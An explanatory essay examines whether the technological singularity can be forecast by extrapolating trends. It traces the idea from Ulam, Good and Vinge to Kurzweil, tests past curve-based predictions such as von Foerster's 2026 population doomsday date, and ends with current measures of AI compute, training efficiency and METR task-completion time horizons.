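# Whether the technological singularity can be treated as a forecastable trend

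## What is the technological singularity, and what would it take to forecast it?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes progress so fast that earlier ways of predicting the future fail. In most versions, the intelligence is artificial. People build a machine that is better than they are at research and engineering, that machine builds a better one, and change soon becomes too fast for humans to understand. Some forecasters estimate when this will happen by extending measured trends, such as the speed of computers or the scores of AI systems on tests, while others argue that no trend leads to a singularity.

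The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for instance by shooting off to infinity. An early use of it for human history is in Ulam's (1958) obituary *John von Neumann*, which recalls a conversation between Ulam and his friend von Neumann, a mathematician and computing pioneer, about the accelerating progress of technology. That progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam does not record which of them made the remark, and it does not mention thinking machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it approaches no single value, not even infinity, but we can't tell whether the speaker meant the term that strictly.

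On the next page Ulam described how von Neumann made forecasts. He drew on his vast knowledge of history by "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical term for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Ulam recalled that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were right, but von Neumann also wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately afterwards.

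In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) supplied a mechanism for the singularity. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. However, it does not follow from this argument that each round of design would come sooner than the last or bring as large an improvement.

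*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) linked the word "singularity" to a mechanism, the creation of superhuman intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, prepared the essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He expected progress to speed up by analogy with the advantage humans have over animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run through "what ifs" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations faster still would open a similar gap. He called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our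 models must be discarded". In Vinge's reading, von Neumann had been thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

Most people learned of the idea from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes Kurzweil's description of it as "a future period" of technological change so rapid and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". The singularity in this sense is a period rather than a single moment, and Kurzweil estimated when it would occur by extending long-run exponential trends.

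### Four meanings of one word

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine senses of the term in the literature. In one, the singularity is the moment when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what Vinge meant. Four senses matter most for forecasting because each would need different evidence.

In the simplest sense, the singularity is a capability threshold, the point at which machines overtake people. AI well past that threshold is usually called superintelligence, meaning that it is much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Progress doesn't have to accelerate for machines to cross the threshold. In a sketch that Sandberg formalised, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly, as a + bt, until the two meet. People might still be surprised, because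 they notice differences near their own level far more than differences among machines well below it. Steady progress would look to them like a long period without change, followed by a leap.

In Good's intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates rapidly because AI does the research that improves AI. Yudkowsky (2007) compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, with progress running away if each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. Acceleration alone is weaker evidence of an explosion than it seems, because more money and more chips can also speed up progress. An explosion could also begin before machines surpass people in general ability, or end before they do.

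The term can also refer to a mathematical infinity. An equation has a finite-time singularity if its quantity reaches infinity at a definite date. Sandberg thought that few people, if any, expect real progress to do this, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone working in the field does. Ord points out that even Kurzweil found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. An equation of this kind must stop fitting real progress some time before it reaches infinity. Sandberg compares this to theories of gravity, which contain infinities but still work elsewhere. So it is a mistake to dismiss a growth model merely because it reaches infinity, or to treat the date when it does as the date of a real event.

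Vinge's own sense of the singularity, a limit to prediction, is hard to test because it concerns what forecasters can know. Sandberg concluded that long historical series, such as data on population, economic output and the timing of inventions, can probably neither support nor refute such a limit or an intelligence explosion, because they bear only on a large-scale process that is already under way. Measurements of AI research itself may be better evidence about an intelligence explosion, but it is hard to see what measurement would settle whether there is a limit to prediction.

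### Dating an event that nobody can see past

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In a passage Vinge quotes, Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist in the twentieth century. Yet Vinge held that our models fail at the singularity, and Good declined to say how later machines would work, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" It seems odd to put a date on something defined partly as unpredictable.

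One can estimate when the singularity will arrive without being able to predict what follows, because the date depends only on when a certain kind of machine appears. Vinge described science-fiction writers who extrapolated carefully and ran into "an opaque wall across the future", but he also listed signs that the singularity was approaching, including automation moving into increasingly high-level jobs. In an online debate five years later, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, reduced his position to two claims. The first was that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and the second was that progress after it would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. The second claim is much weaker than saying that later progress would be unknowable, and it leaves the first open to ordinary forecasting.

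Trends can be extrapolated only up to the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and perhaps not quite that far. Yudkowsky complained about people who extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past that point and on to 2099. If AI takes over chip design, the pace set by human designers no longer applies. The same problem could begin earlier, once AI does a large share of the research, so a trend used to predict when smarter-than-human AI will arrive could change before then. The economist Robin Hanson, who took part in the 1998 debate, questioned the timing. He observed that many people would grant that enormous changes are possible over a billion years, but Vinge thought them likely within a few years, and Hanson wanted an analysis that justified the shorter timescale.

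### The shapes of growth

Such an analysis usually starts with a curve, and four are common. Let x be the quantity, t the time, x₀ the starting value and k a positive constant.

| Growth | Rate of change | Value at time t | Doubling time | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dx/dt = kx | x₀e^(kt) | Constant | No |
| Doubly exponential | dx/dt = kx ln x | x₀^(e^(kt)), with x₀ > 1 | Keeps shrinking | No |
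| Hyperbolic | dx/dt = kx² | x₀/(1 − kx₀t) | Shrinks to zero at a finite date | Yes, at t = 1/(kx₀) |
| Logistic (S-curve) | dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K) | K/(1 + (K/x₀ − 1)e^(−kt)) | Nearly constant at first, then lengthens | No; levels off at the ceiling K |

The hyperbolic row is the simplest case. Ord shows that any exponent on x even slightly above 1 also produces an infinity at a finite date.

Fast growth is easy to confuse with growth towards infinity in a finite time. Take the exponential 2^t and the hyperbola 10/(10 − t), with t in years. Both start at 1. At t = 5 the exponential has reached 32 and the hyperbola only 2, so judging by size would suggest that the exponential is the explosive one. At t = 9 the values are 512 and 10. The hyperbola catches up only about three and a half days before t = 10, when the exponential reaches 1,024 and the hyperbola has no finite value. The difference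 shows much earlier in the doubling times. The exponential always takes a year to double, while the hyperbola takes five years to double the first time, two and a half years the second and fifteen months the third.

Shrinking doubling times are not enough to make a quantity reach infinity at a finite date. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the measure follows roughly e^(0.05t²) after t months, which eventually exceeds every exponential but is finite at every date. Doubly exponential growth is even faster and also stays finite. A forecaster who sees acceleration and fits a hyperbola to it has therefore assumed a final date by choosing that formula.

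The logistic curve can mislead forecasters in the opposite way, because it looks exponential at first but later levels off. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles almost every year, but has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years it stands at 31, against 32 for the pure exponential, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. After ten years the figures are 506 and 1,024, and after fifteen they are 970 and 32,768. Sandberg suggests that knowledge might follow such a curve if the universe holds only a finite stock of useful facts, since each one found would make the next harder to find.

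### The parts of a trend forecast

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it to predict future values. To predict a date this way, a forecaster needs a measured quantity, a curve, a threshold on the quantity's scale, and a reason to think the process will continue. A rising measurement is enough to show that AI is improving, and a shortening doubling time shows that the improvement is accelerating, at least on that scale. Neither shows whether AI's own research is the cause, and neither gives a date unless the forecaster sets a threshold.

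Whether progress is "exponential" depends partly on the quantity being measured. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating system. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Taking logarithms does not remove an infinity, since the logarithm of 10/(10 − t) also becomes infinite at t = 10, but other changes of scale do. For example, a system that fails once in 10 tasks is 90% reliable, and one that fails once in 1,000 is 99.9% reliable. A system whose average run between failures is infinite is 100% reliable at that kind of task, though it may be no good at anything else.

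Vinge's forecast had all four parts, some more certain than others. The quantity was the performance of computer hardware, and the curve was its "amazingly steady" growth over the preceding decades. The threshold was far less certain. Vinge reported on a workshop in August 1992 where most participants thought hardware as powerful as the human brain was ten to forty years away. A minority thought that the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case hardware might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computers double in power every eighteen months, a factor of a thousand takes 15 years and a factor of ten billion takes 50. The same curve therefore gives a date of 2007 or 2042, depending on how much a neuron computes. Vinge added that the software would probably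 involve many false starts, so the machines would arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain, but he did not say how much more powerful.

Vinge expected the process to continue because of competition. He argued that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. This explains why people would keep trying, but not whether they would keep succeeding. Vinge also described how they could fail. Engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and the world would have very powerful computers that never "woke up".

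## What became of earlier dates taken from long-run growth curves?

Vinge's window for superhuman intelligence runs until 2030, but an older date from a growth curve has already passed. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of world population and found that it rose to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They said the forecast would hold only if population kept growing as it had for two millennia.

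### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population follows a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that humans might do the opposite because they communicate. People form coalitions, and a bigger coalition may be better at dealing with nature, so the growth rate could rise with population. They wrote this as

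dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants. For any positive k the solution is a hyperbola,

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

which becomes infinite at the date t₀.

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the constants to 24 published estimates of world population. The best fit had t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, k = 0.990 and K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, and the curve typically differed from the data by about 7%. Because k is close to 1, each doubling takes roughly half the time left before t₀. The exact day was a joke, although the decimal .87 does correspond to mid-November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and noted the 5.5-year margin of error.

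The forecast looked more reliable than it was. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also noted that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last data point. That is true in calendar years, but the formula required an endless series of doublings within that 4%. Extrapolated backward, it put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

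Von Foerster probably didn't expect the singularity to happen. *Time* reported this when the article came out, and Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, also reads the prediction as tongue-in-cheek. The article's practical proposal was a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would keep population steady by reducing the average family to slightly more than two children.

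### When population left the curve

The table compares the formula's values with actual population. The figures for 1960 to 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* by the economist Kremer (1993), and the 1999 figure comes from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* by Johansen and Sornette (2001).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual compared with formula |
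|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% above |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 13% above |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 12% above |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% above |
| October 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 12% below |

For three decades, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two follow-ups in *Science*: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, found that the formula was right only until the 1990s.

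However, the growth rate departed from the formula much earlier. The formula predicted that population would grow by about 1.9% a year in the 1970s and 2.4% a year in the 1980s. Kremer's figures for actual growth are 1.9% and 1.8%. Johansen and Sornette put the peak at 2.1%, in 1970. So the growth rate stopped rising about 25 years before the population fell below the curve, and anyone who checked only the population's size would have missed it. The formula predicted that population would be doubling every six months by the end of 2025. The actual population is now about 8.3 billion and is growing by less than 1% a year.

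### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues had a curve and a loose story about coalitions. Kremer supplied an economic mechanism with two parts. The first is that more people produce more ideas. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, then technology A improves at a rate proportional to the population p:

(dA/dt)/A = gp

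where g is research productivity per person. The second part comes from Thomas Malthus. Better technology feeds more people, and population grows until income per person is back at subsistence level. With a fixed amount of land, this makes p proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)), where α measures how strongly output depends on labour. Putting the two together gives

(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1 − α)

The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population itself, which is von Foerster's equation with k = 1.

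Kremer tested whether larger populations grow faster, using estimates going back a million years. Across 37 periods, annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each extra billion people. The older population figures are rough, so a natural experiment provides a more interesting test. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500 their technology ranked in exactly the order of their land area, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But when Kremer calibrated the model to the Old World, it predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, well below the estimate of 0.36.

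This is decent evidence for the mechanism, but the simple equation still gives a bad forecast. With the 1990 population and Kremer's coefficient of 0.52, it predicts an infinite population in about 2026, almost the same year as von Foerster's. Kremer knew this would not happen and explained why. Population can grow only so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, incomes rise above subsistence. Richer people eventually have fewer children, partly because of the rising value of their time and the cost of education. The feedback loop ended because better technology no longer produced more people, though more people may still have produced more ideas.

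This would have been hard to establish from the population series alone. Kremer ran a standard statistical test for a break in the trend at 1970 and found little evidence for one, although the growth rate had peaked two decades earlier. A second version of the test, which gave every period equal weight, did find a break. Kremer believed in the change mainly because he could attribute the slow growth to higher incomes rather than to wars or epidemics.

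By the standard Ord proposes for such models, the hyperbola succeeded for most of its run because it fitted the data better than an exponential and helped explain the acceleration, even though it eventually stopped working. The date was its least reliable result because it depended entirely on the part of the curve where the model had to fail. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, observed a month before the predicted doomsday date that hyperbolic growth had returned as a hypothesis about software. Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec had proposed feedback models of that kind decades earlier. Human population growth slowed as people became richer and had fewer children, but this wouldn't limit copies of an AI system, so if the software feedback loop breaks, it will be for a different reason.

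### The date moves to 2052

In 2001, the physicists Johansen and Sornette revisited the problem using population data up to 1998, estimates of world economic output, and stock market indices. They concluded that all three had grown faster than exponentially and pointed to the same critical date, 2052 ± 10.

The agreement is weaker than it looks. They found that many different curves fit such data almost equally well. When they let the computer choose the date, a plain power law gave 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones index and 2067 for the S&P index. They then added oscillations that speed up as the critical date approaches, a pattern they had used in their work on how materials break. This moved the population date to 2056, but a second solution that fit nearly as well gave 2079. To get the ± 10, they dropped a few points at a time from either end of the series. Seven of the eight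 versions roughly agreed, but the one that stopped at 1970 did not. The range therefore measures how much the date moves when a few data points change, and leaves out most of the uncertainty about which formula to use.

Their stock market forecast can be tested more precisely. Their best curve had the Dow reaching 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, although they warned readers to be very skeptical of the later part. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. To reach 100,000 in 2026, it would then have had to grow to two and a half times that level in under three years.

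Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since 1970, but replied that real systems never reach a mathematical singularity. A coin spinning on a table, for example, turns faster and faster as it settles, until friction stops it. They similarly took slower population growth as a sign that humanity was already entering the transition. The physics is reasonable, but the argument makes the forecast very hard to refute, because both faster and slower growth now count as evidence for it. If the "change of regime" was the fall in birth rates, it began about eighty years before the date they gave for it.

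### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil used computing power where von Foerster had used population. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argued that technology improves exponentially because people use the products of one stage to build the next, as when engineers design new chips on existing computers. His best-known evidence is a chart of how many calculations per second $1,000 buys, covering about a century and five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He estimated that the doubling time fell from three years in 1910–1950 to two years in 1950–1966, and then to one year.

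Kurzweil said in a radio interview that the growth "doesn't become infinite but it does become vast", according to a reader of *Singularity draft review* (2005), the economist John Quiggin's review of Kurzweil's book. Another reader, Tyler Emerson, cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 10⁵⁰ calculations per second. That is so far above the speed of any existing machine that physics alone would not stop the trend this century. But engineers may not be able to keep approaching that limit at the same speed, and they may not find anyone to pay for the work.

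To get a date from the chart, Kurzweil needed a threshold. The 2001 essay put the human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and had $1,000 buying that much in about 2023 and the equivalent of all human brains in about 2049. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) set the singularity at 2045 by a similar calculation:

- A brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion people perform 10²⁶.
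- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second.
- The world spends about $1 trillion a year on computing, which buys 10³⁵.
- The machines built in that one year are therefore a billion times as powerful as all human brains.

Kurzweil's threshold of a billion doesn't come from the chart. If he had chosen a million, his predicted date for the singularity would have been nearly eight years earlier, assuming that computing power doubles about every nine months, as the 2001 essay does.

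Kurzweil's other famous date is 2029, when he expected a machine to reach human-level intelligence and pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation. The hardware chart alone can't give this date, because a fast computer also needs the right software to be intelligent. Kurzweil expected that software to come largely from studying the brain. Brain scanners were also improving exponentially, so he thought researchers would be able to model one region after another and copy how each worked. This was the weakest step in his forecast, because he had a century of data on computing per dollar but no comparable data on intelligence.

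Hardware has improved more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI found in 2022 that the performance per dollar of graphics chips, which do most AI computing, had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale for $1,599 in late 2022, performs about 8 × 10¹³ standard 32-bit operations per second. Per $1,000, that is some 400 times less than Kurzweil expected for 2023, or about 50 times less if one counts the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that AI systems can often use. AI advanced quickly anyway, because companies spent far more than $1,000 on each system and found better ways to train it. If human-level AI does arrive by 2029, Kurzweil's date will have been right, but only partly because of the hardware trend he charted.

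In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates but described 2045 mainly as the point when people merge with AI and multiply their own intelligence a millionfold, which is a different threshold from the one he used in 2005. Hardware prices had also fallen more slowly than his original schedule required. If 2045 was read off a curve, it is strange that the date stayed the same when both the curve and the threshold had changed.

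Kurzweil also plotted the time between major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, and these gaps shrink as they approach the present. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* fits this series with a simple function that has a singularity near 2029, and fits a separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov with one near 2027. The function closely resembles the one von Foerster fitted to population. The three series give dates within a few years of each other, but population left its curve long ago, and the other two series depend on someone deciding what counts as a major event. People know far more about recent centuries than about remote ones, so almost any list they make will have more events close to the time of writing.

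### How accurate were Kurzweil's predictions?

Kurzweil's defenders often cite his record, which is based mostly on the predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In 2010 he graded 147 of the predictions for 2009. He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 86%. "Essentially correct" included predictions he expected to come true within a year or two of the deadline.

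Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent assessment in 2013. He divided the same set of forecasts into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Their verdicts split roughly evenly between right and wrong. In 2020 Armstrong had 34 volunteers grade 105 statements about 2019 in the same way, and more than half of the verdicts were "false", the lowest grade.

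Part of the difference between 86% and about half comes from the grading rules, because Kurzweil graded his own predictions and allowed for lateness. In many predictions, he also confused what a technology could do with how widely people would use it. For example, he expected most text in 2009 to be dictated, but most people still typed, even though speech recognition existed by then. About half right is a respectable score for detailed ten-year forecasts, and I think it is no worse than most forecasters would manage. But accuracy fell sharply at twenty years, and Kurzweil's 2005 forecast put the singularity forty years away.

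### Do exponentials turn into S-curves?

The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled one of the lists of milestones that Kurzweil used, drew the opposite conclusion from it. He argued that natural growth follows S-curves and is never exponential for long. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis fitted both exponential and logistic curves to thirteen sets of milestones beginning with the Big Bang. He preferred the logistic, an S-curve, which implied that change was already at its fastest and would slow from then on.

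Kurzweil answered that each technology follows an S-curve, but a new one takes over as the old one levels off, as transistors did when vacuum tubes reached their limits. If every new technology raises the ceiling by a similar factor and arrives after a similar interval, the stacked S-curves add up to something close to an exponential. A reader of Quiggin's *Singularity review repost* (2012) pointed out that Intel's chips had reached about 3 GHz in 2002 and ran at no more than 3.7 GHz ten years later, whereas five doublings would have taken them to 96 GHz. The S-curve for processor speed had leveled off, but chipmakers put more processors on each chip, so computing per dollar kept rising.

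This answer works only if a successor arrives in time, and five technologies are a short record from which to infer a sixth. But critics have often announced the end of growth too soon. Quiggin noted that chip companies' plans in 2005 covered only the next two or three generations, and that, according to Gordon Moore, they had never covered more. The lack of a visible successor was therefore normal, and weak evidence that growth was about to stop.

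AI progress in 2025 and 2026 fits badly with Modis's forecast that change would slow from about 2002, but it doesn't refute the general point that growth must level off eventually. Modis had the same problem as the people he criticised, because it is hard to estimate a growth curve's ceiling from data that precede the bend. His logistic curve also implied that the universe is about halfway through its life, and a list of milestones is weak evidence for that claim.

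### Does intelligence get harder to build?

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the step from hardware to intelligence. They argued that human-level software would require a deep scientific understanding of how the mind works, and that such understanding doesn't grow exponentially. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they argued, they find more special cases and exceptions, which makes further progress harder. They called this the "complexity brake". AI programs of the time were narrow and brittle, which seemed to support their argument. Allen and Greaves expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

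Kurzweil replied within days, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain's design must be simpler than the finished brain, because the design has to fit in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, so much of the brain's complexity must come from repeating a few patterns and from learning. He also disputed the claim that software improves slowly, citing a benchmark problem in production planning that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000.

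That benchmark was a single, favourable case, and the first argument has held up better. Today's language models learned mostly from enormous amounts of human writing, and their developers did not need a theory of the mind or a scan of the brain. A reader called Freelander suggested something similar in a 2012 comment on Quiggin's repost, writing that humanity's accumulated data would probably be a very important part of a real thinking machine.

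Recent progress has weakened Allen and Greaves's objection more than the other main objections to Kurzweil. Li and colleagues recount that in September 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. In October it released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, then withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. Allen and Greaves thought general ability of this kind would require a science of cognition first, but it arrived without one. The "complexity brake" they described could still apply to AI research itself if each improvement takes more work to find than the last.

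### Will people want that much computing?

In his 2005 review, Quiggin took Moore's law seriously and asked what cheap computing would do to the economy. The answer depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more of something people buy when its price falls. If the price of computing halves and people buy three times as much, they spend 50% more on it, and computing becomes a larger part of the economy. This happens when the elasticity is above 1. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend 25% less, which happens when the elasticity is below 1.

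If the elasticity is low, over decades computing becomes almost free and stops adding to growth, while haircuts and car journeys take as long as ever. If it is high, digital technology takes over one sector after another, and each begins to improve as fast as computers do. Quiggin's example was communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% a year around 1990. A few years of that across the whole economy would make most economic forecasts useless, even if it fell short of Kurzweil's singularity. Growth continues at its familiar 3% or so only if the elasticity stays very close to 1, a condition economists call a knife-edge.

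Quiggin suggested one reason it might stay there. Some problems, such as weather forecasting, need exponentially more computing for each steady gain in performance. If each extra day of accurate forecast takes twice as much computing, and computing power doubles every two years, forecasters gain one day every two years. Exponential growth on Kurzweil's chart then produces only linear growth in the results people care about. Quiggin concluded that the singularity was still best considered science fiction, but would not rule out an economic transformation and thought even a small chance of one was worth planning for.

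Quiggin republished the review on 19 October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a subtitle that compared superhuman AI to fusion power, always 20 years away. Six weeks later he applied the argument to the current AI boom in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026). The price of using AI is falling fast and demand is rising fast, but he could not say whether demand would rise fast enough. He now accepted that AI might radically transform coding and mathematics while leaving many other fields largely unchanged.

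The best reply is that elasticity depends on what computers can do. Information technology's share of the economy stayed roughly constant for decades, when computers could replace only some kinds of work. A machine that can do almost any job competes with all human labour, so the old figure is weak evidence about demand for it. Quiggin concedes much of this, since he expects that superintelligent agents, if they become real, would grow fast enough to take over the economy. The objection also concerns economic growth more than capability, and AI could surpass human ability in research while most of the economy changed slowly. In late November, Quiggin thought the more limited transformation looked "a bit more plausible", but that nobody could tell for sure.

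## Which trends in AI are measured today, and how fast are they moving?

Researchers now measure what AI systems can do, which Kurzweil had little data on, as well as what goes into building them. The main inputs are chips, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and the efficiency of training methods. Researchers summarise the tasks that finished models can do as a time horizon or a capability index.

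### Chips, training compute and efficiency

Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI chips from chipmakers' revenue and analysts' sales figures, then multiplies the number of each type by its speed. In early 2026 it estimated that total computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. That period includes the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT came out, so the figure probably overstates the current pace. Shortages of memory, electricity or money could slow growth further.

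Few companies publish the training compute of their best models, so outsiders have to estimate it. They can do this from the size of the model and the amount of training text, because training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a piece of a word). DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so Epoch AI multiplies 6 by 37 billion by 14.8 trillion and gets about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Another way is to multiply the total hours that the chips ran by their top speed and by the share of that speed they probably reached, often around 30%.

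Estimates of training compute for closed models have a large margin of error. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵, and its range for GPT-5 spans a factor of ten. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high.

Some of these errors should cancel over many models. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI found that the compute used to train the most advanced models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The stock of chips has grown more slowly, so this pace can't continue indefinitely. If the compute for the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year and the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold, the largest run's share of the world's chips must rise by more than a third each year, unless companies train for longer.

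*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, argues that compute trends have real predictive value because they follow from hardware economics. This is a good reason to trust forecasts of compute, but a weaker reason to trust forecasts of ability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took seven to eight times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later. Yet GPT-5 has slightly higher central estimates for both time horizon and capability index.

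Part of the explanation may be algorithmic efficiency, which researchers measure by how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and others estimated that it fell about sixfold a year, or by half about every four and a half months.

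In a rough example from Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, scored almost the same on Epoch's index as the original GPT-4 of March 2023, but was trained with about a seventh of the compute. A sevenfold reduction in 15 months is nearly fivefold a year. But given the error in the GPT-4 estimate alone, the 15-month reduction could be anywhere from threefold to fifteenfold. If outsiders overestimate the compute used to train a new model, they will also underestimate how efficiently its developers trained it. Efficiency gains could slow down as the easy improvements run out, or speed up if AI systems take over the search for improvements.

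### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues, 2025), from the research nonprofit METR, proposed rating AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured as the time a human expert needs. The strongest models tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes, meaning that they were expected to complete tasks of that length about half the time.

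METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. The current set has 228 tasks, ranging from fact lookups to projects that take days. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times they took when they succeeded. An AI agent, meaning a model with access to software tools, then attempts each task about six times, and METR records each attempt as a success or a failure.

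For each model METR then fits a curve of success against task length:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and a and b are constants for that model. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds by the same proportion. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p = 0.5, which is t = 2^(a/b).

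Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and by the same curve it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes. These two points imply that its odds of success fall by about a third each time task length doubles, which gives it about a 40% chance on a 24-hour task. Because the decline is gradual, a model with a 12-hour horizon fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some much longer ones.

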